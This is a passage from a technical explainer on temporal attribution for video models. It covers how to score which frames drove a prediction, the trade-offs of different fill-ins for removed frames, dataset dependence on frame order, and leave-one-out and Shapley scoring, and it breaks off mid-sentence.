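# Temporal attribution: explaining which moments of a video drive a model's decision

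## What temporal attribution asks, and how video models use time

Temporal attribution identifies which moments of a video drove a model's output. A video model takes in a sequence of frames and returns the name of an action, an alarm score, an answer to a question or a command for a robot arm. An attribution scores each part of the input by how much it contributed to one chosen output. It is temporal when the parts are frames, stretches of frames, or regions that extend over time. Engineers use these scores to debug models, and auditors use them to check whether a model got the right answer for a reason that will also hold in other settings.

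Suppose a kitchen robot has a camera on its hand, and its classifier correctly labels a clip "put down plate". Vasu, Raffa and Tadepalli (2026), in *Disentangling Where and When*, use this case to show that a classifier can reach the right label in two ways. It may recognise the plate and infer the action from context, or recognise the downward movement and infer the object. If it depends on the plate, it will fail when a hand covers the plate or a flat lid replaces it. If it depends on the movement, it will fail when someone lowers a different object or sets the plate down along an unusual path. Test accuracy can be the same in both cases, so it doesn't show which failure to expect.

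Appearance evidence is what a single frame can show, such as objects, hands and background. Motion evidence exists only across frames, as a trajectory, a change of state or an order of events. Some decisions need motion evidence. Saha, Gupta and colleagues (2024) point out in *Exploring Explainability in Video Action Recognition* that picking an object up and placing it down can produce identical frames in opposite order.

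Other decisions depend on less motion than one might expect. Vasu and colleagues examined a classifier on EGTEA Gaze+, a set of first-person cooking videos, and looked for the frames whose motion it needed to keep predicting each verb. For "wash", their method kept on average 0.8 of 8 frames, while the classifier stayed about 90% confident. The classifier may therefore be using a shortcut, a cue that predicts the right answer in the training data but isn't what the model should recognise. For example, it might only need to see a sink. They treat the shortcut as a hypothesis for a practitioner to test by changing the video.

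### Parts, scores and targets

Let $f$ be a trained model and $x = (x_1, \dots, x_T)$ a clip of $T$ frames. The target score $s(x)$ is a single number computed from the model's output. An attribution divides the clip into parts and gives part $i$ a score $\phi_i$. Price and Damen (2020), in *Play Fair*, put the question this way for action recognition, with one part per frame, and required the scores to add up:

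$$s(x) = b + \phi_1 + \phi_2 + \dots + \phi_T$$

Here $b$ is the score before the model has seen any frame, set to the frequency of the class in the training data. A frame with a positive $\phi_i$ supports the class, and a frame with a negative one is evidence against it. Many later methods don't require the scores to add up and only rank the frames.

Besides frames, the parts can be segments (runs of adjacent frames), regions (groups of pixels), or tubes (regions that follow an object or patch through successive frames). Finer scores can be pooled into coarser ones. *Expresso-AI* (2026) explains a model that diagnoses depression from video of faces. It scores each frame by summing the relevance of every pixel and colour channel, and these frame scores add up to roughly the model's output. When it pools by facial part instead (mouth, eyebrows, jaw), the total no longer matches the output,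 because relevance outside those parts is left out.

How a video is divided into parts limits what an explanation can show. *REVEX* (Gaya-Morey, Buades-Rubio and colleagues, 2024) notes that all pixels in one region receive the same score, so a region that spans every frame gives each frame the same relevance and loses the timing. A single list of frame scores is also sometimes the wrong format for an explanation, because several non-overlapping sets of frames may each be enough to reproduce a prediction, as *Sufficient Frame Subsets for Video Understanding* (2026) shows. If a clip shows the plate going down twice, neither descent is essential, and a method that removes one at a time could rate both as unimportant.

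None of these scores means anything until someone has fixed the target. The common choices answer different questions about the same clip:

| Target score | What it measures | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted class | Score of the class the model chose | Which moments support this label? |
| Class contrast | Score of one class minus score of another | Why this label and not that one? |
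| Verb or noun | Score from the model's verb or noun output | Which moments support the action, or the object? |
| Answer token | Score of the chosen answer minus its best rival | Why this answer? |
| Change in output | Current score minus the previous score | What made the output move just now? |

The contrast matters most when a model is wrong. In one clip that Price and Damen examined, someone plugs a cable into a laptop and the cable then comes out. The frames of the plugging-in raised the scores of both the correct class and the class that the model wrongly predicted. They look decisive when scored against either class alone, but count for much less when scored against the difference between the two. The weak point is the frame of the unplugging, which gave the correct class too little support.

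Models with separate verb and noun outputs let an auditor ask the plate question directly, though explanations of the two outputs may still point to the same evidence. When Vasu and colleagues fitted one set of weights to pixels and another to frames, the noun score influenced the choice of frames about as strongly as the verb score did. For models that answer questions in words, *Lost in Adaptation* (2026) uses the margin between the chosen answer and its strongest alternative. *When, Where, and Why* (2026) uses the same margin for face labels: $m = g(a) - \max_{c \neq a} g(c)$, where $g$ is the model's score for a label and $a$ is the label to explain.

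Trędowicz, Kubaty and colleagues (2026) found in *READ* that a publicly released video model doesn't store its 400 action classes in alphabetical order. Anyone who assumes it does will see the model run normally but score at chance, and would then explain the wrong class. The team checked accuracy before computing any attributions.

### How models combine frames

Some models cannot use frame order. A temporal segment network (TSN) runs an image network on each frame and averages the results, so it is insensitive to the order of the frames, as *Are you Struggling?* (2024) observes. An explanation in which such a model follows a trajectory must be wrong. Most newer designs mix information across time. *Video Understanding by Design* (2025) surveys their development from two-stream networks, which process images and estimated motion separately, through 3D convolutional models and transformers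 to today's vision-language models.

A 3D convolutional network slides small filters over height, width and time. Each filter covers a few adjacent frames, so it can respond to an edge's movement as well as to the edge itself, and stacked layers widen the span. A network may still gain little from these filters. In *Only Time Can Tell*, Sevilla-Lara, Zha and colleagues (2019) compared accuracy on 50 classes that people struggle to recognise from shuffled frames and 50 that people recognise easily. Among the networks they tested on ordinary images, I3D, a 3D network, had the best overall accuracy (51.5%), but it did only 3.6 points better on the order-dependent classes than on the others, compared with 5.2 points for the plainer R3D. They suspect this is because I3D's filters were initialised from a network trained on still photographs.

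A recurrent network processes frames one after another. Typically, an image network turns each frame into a list of features, and the recurrent part combines those features with the hidden state from the previous step. Information from the first frame can affect the output only if it remains in the hidden state through every later update.

Transformers cut each frame into patches and turn the patches into vectors called tokens. Attention then combines information across tokens, using weights that set how much each token takes from each of the others. A patch in the last frame can draw on the first frame directly, but the computation grows with the square of the number of tokens. In the transformers behind video-language models, later frames can attend to earlier ones but not the reverse. *Causality Matters* (2025) restricted the links between frames and found that sparse connections over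 long gaps supported temporal understanding better than dense connections between neighbouring frames.

State-space models return to the recurrent idea with a simpler update. They carry the past in a state of fixed size, and their cost grows only in proportion to length:

$$h_s = a_s \odot h_{s-1} + b_s$$

At each token $s$, the factors $a_s$ shrink the old state $h_{s-1}$ entry by entry ($\odot$), and the new token adds $b_s$. In the selective versions, both depend on the input. Trędowicz and colleagues study VideoMamba, which turns 16 frames into 3,137 tokens and scans them in both directions. Its classifier uses the state at the end of the backward scan, so the video's first frame enters last and has decayed least, regardless of its content.

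VideoMamba can run that backward scan only because it is a clip model. It has the whole clip before it produces an output, and later frames can affect how it represents earlier ones. A streaming model produces outputs while the video is still arriving. Its output at time $t$ can depend only on frames up to $t$, so only those frames can receive credit. With a streaming model, we can also ask why the output changed, such as why an alarm score rose from one moment to the next, a question that doesn't arise for a clip model. Prediction-change attribution explains this difference between successive outputs.

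Training determines much of how a video model uses time, within the limits set by its architecture. *Latent Video Prediction for World Modeling* (Alrasheed, Yazdan Parast and colleagues, 2026) tests four transformers of the same size by playing clips backwards. Its score multiplies the share of changed predictions that switch to the opposite action (pushing becomes pulling) by the distance the model's internal representation moves. V-JEPA models, which learn by predicting hidden parts of a video in an abstract feature space, scored 2.4 times as high as VideoMAEv2, which learns by reconstructing pixels, and 9 times as high as VideoPrism, which learns partly by matching video to text. VideoPrism changed its predictions most often, but its changes made the least sense. An auditor therefore can't infer from the type of network how much a model relies on motion, and has to measure it on that model.

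### Attribution and its neighbours

Temporal attribution methods fall into three families. Removal methods replace part of the video with filler, rerun the model and record how far the target score drops. Mask optimisation searches for a small set of pixels or frames, expressed as weights between 0 and 1, that keeps the target score high by itself. Internal methods read the model's gradients, attention or recurrent state, and often need only one forward pass (one run of the model on one input) and at most one backward pass.

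Internal methods use attention weights, but the weights are not themselves attributions. *CircuitProbe* (2025) measures how much of its attention each component of a video-language model directs to the video, and over how many frames that attention spreads. These measurements show where information comes from, but not how it affected the answer. For this reason, Trędowicz and colleagues warn that attention weights alone may not give a faithful explanation, meaning one that matches what the model relied on.

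Event localisation means finding when something happened, whereas temporal attribution means finding which moments the model used, and a model can use the wrong ones. On instructional videos with annotated steps, the highest-scoring frame under READ fell inside the annotated step in 53–59% of clips, compared with 44–52% for a randomly chosen frame. For the remaining clips, the annotations don't show whether the attribution was wrong or the model relied on other frames. The same problem arises with images. Saha and colleagues show a heatmap for "playing tennis" that covers the court but not the players. They present this as a limitation of the heatmap method, and it may be one, but a correct heatmap would look the same if the classifier recognised tennis by the court.

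A model's written explanation of its answer is another output, and it may not match the computation that produced the answer. *Lost in Adaptation* compares a model's written reasoning with its frame scores on a question about a mystery film. The frame scores concentrate on a phone call, and the model wrongly concludes that the victim died because help was delayed. The reasoning and the scores agree in this hand-picked example, but they don't have to, so written reasoning cannot replace frame scores.

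### Datasets, and which of them need order

Five datasets recur in this field. Something-Something V2 (SSv2) has 220,847 clips in 174 classes, according to *Temporal Distinct Representation Learning for Action Recognition* (2020). Its labels name a manipulation but not the object, as in "pushing something from left to right". Kinetics-400 has 400 classes of human action in clips of about ten seconds. *Rethinking Motion Representation* (2020) reports around 300,000 videos for Kinetics-400, and 13,320 videos in 101 classes for the older UCF101. EPIC-Kitchens contains first-person kitchen video with a verb and a noun for each action. COIN covers 180 everyday procedures and marks when each step starts and ends, which makes it useful for checking timing. But COIN is a list of YouTube links, and when Trędowicz and colleagues tried 10,526 of them, 7,587 no longer worked.

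Most actions in Kinetics-400 can be recognized without knowing the order of the frames. *STM* (2019) reports that the scene and objects in a single frame reveal most of them, and places UCF101 in the same group. *Action recognition with spatial-temporal discriminative filter banks* (2019) found a plain image network competitive on Kinetics-400, but describes temporal information as essential on the first version of Something-Something.

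The human evidence complicates that contrast. Sevilla-Lara and colleagues showed people 15 to 30 videos per class, either intact or with the frames shuffled, and asked them to pick from 5 to 15 similar labels. They alternated the shuffled frames between the left and right halves of the screen so that viewers wouldn't see false movement. They looked for classes that people recognised more than 70% of the time in intact videos, and whose recognition fell by more than 40 points (Kinetics) or 60 points (Something-Something, first version) when the frames were shuffled. They also added some classes that viewers often confused with others. Only 32 of 400 Kinetics classes and 18 of 174 Something-Something classes were selected. The 60-point threshold is strict, so 18 is probably a low count. Still, people could name many Something-Something actions, such as "folding something", from shuffled frames,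 so the class matters more than the dataset in an audit.

UCF101 splits in a similar way. *Disentangling Static and Dynamic Information for Reducing Static Bias in Action Recognition* (2025) identifies 13 classes that people find hard to recognise without several frames and 13 that they recognise easily with the frames in any order. In EPIC-Kitchens, the noun is often visible in one frame, while the verb may depend on direction. *Teaching Time Without Losing General Retrieval* (2026) trained a video search model that improved on its starting model by 12.6 points on a time-sensitive test drawn from EPIC-Kitchens, but shuffling the frames cut the gain to 0.6 points. In COIN, order probably matters less for recognising a task, such as opening a champagne bottle, than for recognising its steps.

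Benchmarks for video-language models can be just as lenient about frame order. *What Happens When* (2025) found that LLaVA-OneVision kept over 82% of its accuracy across nine benchmarks when the frames were shuffled. *Moment-Video* (2026) used harder questions about brief events and found that shuffling lowered accuracy by 2.4 to 7.9 points in three models. On a smaller subset of the questions, removing the frames that held the answer lowered accuracy by 7.7 to 15.0 points. Losses can be larger on particular types of question. For one model, shuffling nearly halved accuracy on counting questions, from 21.4% to 11.0%.

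Shuffling, however, both destroys the order of the frames and gives the model input unlike its training videos. *Are you Struggling?* separated these effects on videos of people assembling things. Models trained on ordered frames fell to nearly random accuracy when tested on shuffled ones. Models both trained and tested on shuffled frames did much better, though still worse than with ordered frames. Part of the original drop therefore came from the unfamiliar input. Any method that explains a model by altering its video risks mistaking the effect of unfamiliar input for the effect of losing information.

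## Removing frames without creating false motion

Removal methods score a frame by removing it and rerunning the model, but the removal is difficult. Most classifiers accept only a fixed number of frames (8 for TimeSformer and 80 for TPN, in the versions that Gaya-Morey and colleagues tested), and Price and Damen note that models rarely have any way to represent a missing input. Even when a network can run on a shorter clip, deleting frames creates false motion. If frames 4 and 5 are deleted, frame 6 directly follows frame 3 and every later frame moves up two places, so the event appears to happen faster than it did.

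Explanation methods replace the frames they remove with a fill-in. *MoCKEFA* (Wijayasingha, 2026), which explains a classifier through a few representative frames, requires the fill-in to reveal nothing about the removed frames and to keep the input close to what the model normally receives. These conditions conflict because the most natural content for the gap is whatever was there before.

### A ball with two frames missing

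Suppose a ball crosses the picture at 10 pixels per frame, moving from position 0 in frame 1 to position 70 in frame 8. We want to know whether a classifier needed frames 4 and 5, where the ball is at 30 and 40. Reversal and shuffling need a longer stretch to rearrange, so we apply them to frames 3 to 6.

| Treatment | Ball position, frame by frame | Steps between frames |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0, 10, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60, 70 | 10 throughout |
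| Black or mean frame | 0, 10, 20, none, none, 50, 60, 70 | Ball vanishes, then reappears |
| Blur | 0, 10, 20, (30), (40), 50, 60, 70 | 10 throughout, but faint in the gap |
| Freeze the past | 0, 10, 20, 20, 20, 50, 60, 70 | 10, 10, 0, 0, 30, 10, 10 |
| Freeze the future | 0, 10, 20, 50, 50, 50, 60, 70 | 10, 10, 30, 0, 0, 10, 10 |
| Freeze to the middle, or nearest kept frame | 0, 10, 20, 20, 50, 50, 60, 70 | 10, 10, 0, 30, 0, 10, 10 |
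| Interpolation | 0, 10, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60, 70 | 10 throughout |
| Reverse frames 3 to 6 | 0, 10, 50, 40, 30, 20, 60, 70 | 10, 40, −10, −10, −10, 40, 10 |
| Shuffle frames 3 to 6 (one draw) | 0, 10, 40, 20, 50, 30, 60, 70 | 10, 30, −20, 30, −20, 30, 10 |
| Drop the frames | 0, 10, 20, 50, 60, 70 | 10, 10, 30, 10, 10 |

Frames 3 and 6 fix where the ball is on either side of the gap. If $p_t$ is its position in frame $t$, then any fill-in that keeps those two frames and shows the ball in between must satisfy

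$$(p_4 - p_3) + (p_5 - p_4) + (p_6 - p_5) = p_6 - p_3 = 30$$

A fill-in can spread those 30 pixels over three steps or pack them into one, but it can't get rid of them.

### Black, grey, blurred and borrowed frames

A black frame removes the ball, the background and the movement. It also adds two flashes, one where the black begins and one where it ends. Nearly every pixel changes at once, and a filter that responds to change over time may react to that far more strongly than to a ball moving 10 pixels. Grey frames, or frames set to the average of the training data, weaken the flashes but don't remove them.

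Gaya-Morey and colleagues covered regions of a video rather than whole frames, and found that solid colours such as black added so much noise that the networks could no longer identify the class, whichever region was covered. They switched to blur and softened the edges of the covered regions. A similar problem occurs in video generation. *PISCO* (2026), a system that inserts objects into existing videos, uses an encoder that compresses several frames together. Blanking the missing frames gave the encoder out-of-distribution input, and the resulting videos flickered, had wrong colours and showed incomplete objects. Copying the nearest available frame into each gap largely avoided these problems.

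Blur removes fine detail but keeps the broad layout of colour and light, which makes it a reasonable fill-in for part of a frame. Vasu and colleagues use it only there, for this reason, and replace whole frames by copying. Blur is a poor way to remove a moment in time because a blurred ball still moves from position 30 to position 40, so the movement survives in a weaker form. Stronger blur weakens the movement further, but it also brings the frame closer to a flat colour, which causes flashes.

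Frames borrowed from other videos look natural individually. Analysts often use them as replacements when computing Shapley values, which average a part's contribution over many combinations of parts. In our example, two frames of a street scene might replace part of the ball's path. This removes the ball completely from those frames, but it adds two cuts and new content that may affect the classifier. Averaging over many donor videos evens out the effects of their content but not of the cuts, and each donor requires another forward pass. Wijayasingha rejects the approach for video because it produces out-of-distribution clips, though the main comparison in *MoCKEFA* tests freezing only against black frames.

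### Freezing

Freezing repeats a neighbouring frame in place of the missing ones. This removes the movement between the missing frames and anything that only they showed, but keeps the scene, the lighting and the objects in place. It also adds a stretch of identical frames and, usually, a jump. With past freezing, the ball stops at 20 for three frames and then jumps to 50. With future freezing, the jump comes before the pause, and with freezing to the middle, it comes halfway through.

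*MoCKEFA* also tries a random split between past and future, and a variant named "late" that runs the model on the past-frozen clip and on the future-frozen clip and averages the two scores. Averaging scores is safer than averaging pictures, which produces ghosts. Mänttäri, Broomé and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting video features*, define freezing so that it can act at partial strength:

$$\tilde{x}_t = (1 - m_t)\, x_t + m_t\, \tilde{x}_{t-1}$$

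Here $x_t$ is the original frame, $\tilde{x}_t$ is its replacement, and $m_t$ ranges from 0 (keep) to 1 (repeat the previous frame). Partial values let a computer search for the most damaging mask by small adjustments. But if $m_t$ is 0.5 for frames 4 and 5, the new frame 5 shows a half-strength ball at 40 and quarter-strength balls at 30 and 20. To avoid this blending, Vasu and colleagues always copy a whole frame, the nearest one that the explanation has kept.

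They say that such copying reduces temporal dynamics "to exactly zero". This is true inside a block of identical frames, where the ball doesn't move, but at the edge of the block the ball makes all of the missing movement in one step. In one of their examples, a classifier labels a clip "pour water", and their method keeps two of its eight frames, numbered 3 and 6 when counting from 0. Under the nearest-frame rule, the clip becomes five copies of frame 3 followed by three copies of frame 6. The cut between them is a kind of motion that the original never had. Copying removes all motion from the clip only when a single frame is kept.

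The edge also makes some moments look more important than others. The jump grows with the length of the gap. Removing $k$ frames in the middle of the ball's path gives a jump of $10(k+1)$ pixels. The jump also grows with speed, so a ball moving twice as fast would jump 60 pixels instead of 30. At the end of a clip there is no jump, because past freezing of frames 7 and 8 leaves the ball resting at 50. A segment in the middle of a fast movement may score higher than one at the end of the clip partly because removing it disturbs the clip more.

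To measure how much different fill-ins disturb a model, Wijayasingha took clips that the method had already reduced to keyframe groups, which are runs of frames that one frame can stand for. Wijayasingha then removed one group at random from each clip, filled the gap and compared the model's embeddings (its internal lists of features) before and after. On UCF101, with a 3D convolutional network, the embeddings diverged by 0.086 for black frames and about 0.041 for every kind of freezing. On Something-Something V2, with a V-JEPA transformer, the difference between the two was much smaller, at 0.018 for black frames and 0.013 to 0.014 for freezing.

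The experiment supports freezing over black frames, most clearly on UCF101. It gives little reason to prefer one direction of freezing, since the variants differ by less than 2% on UCF101 and about 6% on Something-Something. The two datasets were also tested with different networks, so the difference between their results could come from the data or the network. The clips already contained repeated frames before the test began, which may have favoured a fill-in that repeats frames. The score is also ambiguous, because a fill-in that put the removed frames back unchanged would get a perfect zero. A small shift can therefore mean either that the fill-in looks natural or that it failed to remove anything.

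### Interpolated and generated frames

Interpolation estimates the missing frames from those on either side. For the ball, it gives 30 and 40, the same positions we removed. It adds no jump, but in this case it also removes nothing, so the two frames would score zero however much the model relied on them. Wijayasingha rejects interpolation for this reason. *Sufficient Frame Subsets for Video Understanding* extends the objection to modern generative models, which may rebuild more of the removed content than interpolation does.

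The model might work out the missing positions by itself, as Wijayasingha accepts. If the classifier can infer them from frames 3 and 6, then it didn't need frames 4 and 5, and a low score is correct. If an outside tool fills them in, the low score may only reflect the tool's ability. Interpolation does remove information when events in the gap are hard to predict. If the ball had bounced back and forth between frames 3 and 6, interpolation would have replaced the bounce with steady movement. Interpolation can therefore test whether the model relied on something that the neighbouring frames don't imply.

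*What Makes a Video a Video* (Huang, Ramanathan and colleagues, 2018) used generated frames to measure how much of the accuracy lost by freezing a video is due to unfamiliar input. When one frame was repeated 16 times to fill the input of C3D, a 3D convolutional network, accuracy on UCF101 fell from 79% to 54%. This 25-point drop may overstate the contribution of motion, because a frozen clip is also unfamiliar to the network.

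To test that reading, they trained a generator that turns one frame into a full clip. It learned to reproduce the features that C3D computes from real videos, without class labels or any information about the motion in the clip being tested. Replacing the frozen clips with generated ones shrank the gap from 25 points to 9. They then used C3D to pick the frame that, judged on its own, gave the most confident prediction, which shrank the gap to 6. On Kinetics, repeating one frame cut accuracy from 47% to 31%, and combining the generator with frame selection reduced the loss to about 5 points.

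Huang and colleagues conclude that most of the drop on UCF101 comes from the shift in distribution. The experiment is strong evidence that a fully frozen clip can mislead, but 16 points is probably too high an estimate for the effect of unfamiliarity alone. Given a still of someone juggling, the generator adds movement around the person, which makes the clip look more normal but also gives the classifier movement typical of juggling. The recovered accuracy combines both effects. Some actions still needed the real motion after this procedure, including push-ups, which gained 25 points from it.

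This makes a freezing test more informative when confidence stays high than when it collapses. Vasu and colleagues suggest checking their suspected shortcut for "wash" by freezing the whole clip on its most informative frame. If confidence stays high, the model didn't need the washing movement, because the frozen clip contains none. If confidence collapses, the cause could be either the missing movement or the unnatural stillness.

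### Reversal and shuffling

Reversing a stretch of frames keeps every frame in the clip and changes only the order. In the ball example, reversing frames 3 to 6 replaces their forward movement with three backward steps and creates a 40-pixel jump at each end of the stretch. Reversing the whole clip avoids the jumps, but it tests the model's general sensitivity to direction rather than the importance of any particular moment.

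Mänttäri and colleagues ran the whole-clip test on two networks they had trained from scratch. One was I3D, a 3D convolutional network, and the other was a convolutional LSTM, a recurrent network that keeps the spatial layout of each frame. They measured F1, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1.

| Network | Something-Something V2, forward | Reversed | KTH, forward | Reversed |
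|---|---|---|---|---|
| I3D | 0.43 | 0.09 | 0.86 | 0.80 |
| Convolutional LSTM | 0.23 | 0.05 | 0.84 | 0.78 |

KTH contains six actions, such as boxing, waving and running, filmed against plain backgrounds. Poses distinguish most of them, and several look much the same played forwards or backwards. Something-Something has many pairs of opposite classes, such as moving something left to right and moving it right to left. Reversing a clip of the first shows the second, so a model that answers "right to left" has described its input correctly, but the test marks it wrong. The drop in accuracy on reversed clips can therefore include correct descriptions.

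Reversing a clip can lead a video-language model to choose the opposite answer. *ORDO* (2026) trains such models on material in which the answer depends on frame order, then tests them on TOMATO, a benchmark of questions about motion. On 457 questions whose answer has an opposite in time (accelerating and decelerating, for instance), the two trained models chose the opposite for 54.5% and 47.3% of reversed clips, compared with 19.9% and 25.8% for the same models before this training. *From Knowing to Judging Temporal Relations in Video LLM-as-a-Judge via Self-Generated Comparisons* (2026) compared reversal with shuffling in models trained to judge statements about the order of events. Shuffling mostly removed evidence, which pushed the models' judgements towards chance, while reversal pushed them below chance by supplying evidence for the other answer.

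Freezing and reversing the same moment can therefore give very different results. In one KTH clip of handclapping, Mänttäri and colleagues found that freezing the most important frames cut I3D's score from 0.999 to 0.026, while reversing them left it at 0.999. Clapping looks much the same in reverse, so an analyst who used only reversal would have concluded that the movement didn't matter. In a Something-Something clip of "moving something up", reversal even raised the recurrent network's score, from 0.546 to 0.764.

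Video-language models add a further complication because they attach a position code to each part of the input to mark its place in the sequence. *What Does a Temporal Benchmark Score Measure?* (2026) separates three influences on a model's answer about a reversed video: the order of the pictures, the position codes, and the model's bias towards the usual course of such events. The pictures favour the reversed events, while the other two can favour the forward ones. One model in the study determined order from the position codes, whereas Qwen3-VL relied mainly on the pictures. Anyone who reverses frames for such a model has to decide whether the position codes move with the frames, and should report the choice.

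Shuffling also keeps all the frames, but it scrambles their order instead of reversing it. Sevilla-Lara and colleagues describe it as a way to remove temporal information, but for a model that computes motion, it also adds some. In the draw above, the ball jumps forward 30 pixels and back 20, twice. Vasu and colleagues object to shuffling because it creates such false trajectories, with circular motions a particular problem.

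The length of the shuffled pieces also matters. Shuffling adjacent frames in pairs preserves short movements and destroys only the longer order. In *ORDO*, shuffling single frames lowered the trained models' scores on TOMATO by 24 to 30 points, and keeping pairs intact recovered only about 1.5 points. Those models must have relied mostly on order over longer stretches.

When shuffling changes nothing, the result may apply only to the task tested. *Why Do Vision Language Models Struggle To Recognize Human Emotions?* (2026) shuffled videos of facial expressions. Qwen3-VL's score on one dataset barely moved, from 0.551 to 0.554, while the scores of specialised video networks fell sharply. This supports the conclusion that Qwen3-VL didn't need the order for those faces and those questions. The paper goes too far in calling it definitive evidence that the model treats a video as an unordered bag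 of frames, since the same model follows the order of events in *What Does a Temporal Benchmark Score Measure?*

### Models that accept fewer frames

Price and Damen avoid fill-ins altogether. They argue that the choice of replacement has a large effect on the scores, and that duplicated frames are out-of-distribution and can produce uncharacteristic responses, for which they cite Huang and colleagues. Their solution is a model that accepts clips of different lengths. It combines several small networks, each built for a particular number of frames:

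$$f^{\text{ms}}(X) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{s=1}^{n} \operatorname*{mean}_{|X'| = s} f^{s}(X')$$

Here $X$ is the set of available frames in order, $f^s$ is the network for $s$ frames, and the mean is taken over all selections $X'$ of $s$ frames that keep this order. The largest size, $n$, is the number of available frames or 8, whichever is smaller. A full eight-frame clip has 255 selections across all sizes. Without frames 4 and 5 there are 63, and none of them contains invented content. The computation stays manageable because an image network computes each frame's features once, and only the small networks on top run again.

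Dropping frames in this way removes their content without adding any new image content. It also loses the timing, because the model has no indication that two frames are missing between 20 and 50. The 30-pixel step remains, but it should do less harm here than in a 3D convolutional network, because the networks here compare the features of separate frames, and those built for short selections normally work with frames that are far apart.

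Wijayasingha objects that the resulting scores explain the multi-scale model, not the original one. *Sufficient Frame Subsets for Video Understanding*, by the same author, repeats the objection, and *MoCKEFA* adds that training several networks takes a lot of computation. Price and Damen partly anticipated the objection by stressing that the same networks produce both the predictions and the attributions. If a team deploys the multi-scale model, the objection doesn't apply, because the explanations describe the deployed system. It does apply if an auditor receives a finished 3D convolutional network and builds a multi-scale substitute to explain it, since the substitute may rely on different frames even when it gives the same answers.

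Freezing disturbs a model less than black frames do, but the disturbance may still be large, so the objection to duplicated frames stands. *Sufficient Frame Subsets for Video Understanding* responds that it removes only the frames whose absence changes the prediction least. This protects the prediction but doesn't make the frozen clip resemble ordinary video. On UCF101, the frozen clips selected for one network raised the probability of the predicted class by 41% on average, relative to the original videos. The rise might be due to the removal of distracting frames, or to an effect of the frozen input itself. In *MoCKEFA*, attributions were worse on average when the frozen clips had raised the model's confidence, and Wijayasingha suspects that a shift in distribution is the cause.

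The dispute hardly arises for some models. A network that averages separate results for each frame, such as TSN, accepts any number of frames. Recurrent networks can also run on shorter sequences, though their training may have included few of them. *PISCO* suggests a compromise for transformers. It fills the gap with copied frames so that the encoder receives a normal-looking clip, then hides the tokens from those copies so that later stages can distinguish real content from filler. Using this method for explanation would still require a model trained to handle hidden tokens.

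### Choosing a fill-in

Each fill-in changes the video in its own way, so the right one depends on the question.

| Question about the model | Suitable fill-in | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Did it need the movement in this stretch? | Freezing | The jump at the edge |
| Is one still frame enough? | Freezing the whole clip on that frame | Unnatural stillness, if the score falls |
| Does direction matter? | Reversal | Evidence for the opposite action; symmetrical actions |
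| Does order matter at all? | Shuffling, with several draws | Erratic false movement |
| Did it need something that the neighbouring frames don't imply? | Interpolation | Evidence that the tool restores |
| Did it need this part of the picture? | Blur | Faint shapes that still move |
| Did it need these frames, if it accepts shorter clips? | Dropping them | Lost timing |
| Would it cope if the camera cut out? | Black frames | Little, if real failures look like this |

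Freezing is the sensible default for most work on individual moments. On a live stream, only freezing from the past is possible, because the later frames don't exist yet.

The analysis should then be repeated with a second fill-in that has a different weakness. Past and future freezing are easy to compare, but both contain the same 30-pixel jump and differ only in where it falls, so freezing and interpolation make a better pair. If the score drops under both, the jump can't be the whole explanation, because interpolation has no jump. If it drops only under freezing, either the jump caused the drop or interpolation restored the evidence. Freezing an uneventful stretch of the same clip, chosen so that the jump is about as large, helps to distinguish these cases. If the score drops just as much, the model is probably reacting to the jump. Retraining the classifier on frozen clips would make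 the jumps familiar, but it would also produce a different model, and Wijayasingha's objection would apply again. Frames that rank high under one fill-in and low under the other should be reported as unresolved.

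## Scoring frames and segments by their effect on the output

Once an analyst has chosen a fill-in, the model can compute a target score $v(S)$ for any set of frames $S$, with the fill-in replacing all other frames. Scoring methods differ in which sets they run and how they turn the results into one number per frame. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, survey such methods and stress that the scores are meaningful only relative to choices such as the definition of $v$.

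A model might label a three-frame clip "putting something down". Frame 1 shows a hand holding a plate above a table, frame 2 shows a blurred arm, and frame 3 shows the plate on the table.

| Frames present | None | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1, 2 | 1, 3 | 2, 3 | 1, 2, 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target score | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.9 |

The full clip raises the score from 0.1 to 0.9, so there is a rise of 0.8 to explain. Frame 1 or frame 3 alone raises the score by only 0.1, but the two together raise it by 0.7, because both are needed to see that the plate has moved.

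### Leave-one-out

The leave-one-out score of a frame is the drop in the target score when that frame goes and all the others stay. With $N$ for the full set of frames,

$$\ell_i = v(N) - v(N \setminus \{i\})$$

Frame 1 gets $0.9 - 0.3 = 0.6$, frame 2 gets $0.9 - 0.8 = 0.1$, and frame 3 gets $0.9 - 0.3 = 0.6$. These scores add up to 1.3, well over the 0.8 to be explained. Removing either frame 1 or frame 3 breaks up the pair, so the method counts the pair's effect twice.

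The total can also be too low. *Portfolio Performance Attribution via Shapley Value* (2021) applies the same formula to the sources of an investment portfolio's performance and gives a simple case in which both parts score zero, even though there is performance to attribute.

Leave-one-out still exactly answers the narrow question of whether the output would have changed if one frame alone had been missing. An engineer who worries about a camera that occasionally loses a frame needs that answer and doesn't need the scores to add up. The method also takes little computation, with one forward pass per frame plus one for the intact clip.

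### Shapley values

In 1953, Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide a team's winnings among its members. Applied to video, the method adds frames to the clip one at a time and credits each with the resulting change in the model's score. Because that change depends on which frames are already present, the method averages each frame's credit over every possible order.

| Order of joining | Frame 1 adds | Frame 2 adds | Frame 3 adds |
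|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| 1, 3, 2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| 2, 1, 3 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.6 |
| 2, 3, 1 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.2 |
| 3, 1, 2 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 3, 2, 1 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| **Average** | **0.367** | **0.067** | **0.367** |

The averages add up to 0.8. Frames keep their video order regardless of the order in which they join, so when frame 3 joins before frame 1, frame 1 still comes first in the model's input once both are present.

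Many orders lead to the same comparison, so the usual formula runs over selections instead. For $n$ frames,

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

The fraction is the share of orderings of the frames in which exactly the frames in $S$ come before frame $i$. With three frames, it is 1/3 when $S$ is empty, 1/6 when $S$ contains one of the other two frames, and 1/3 when it contains both.

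Shapley's argument for this average is that no other rule meets a short list of conditions. Price and Damen state the conditions for frames as follows:

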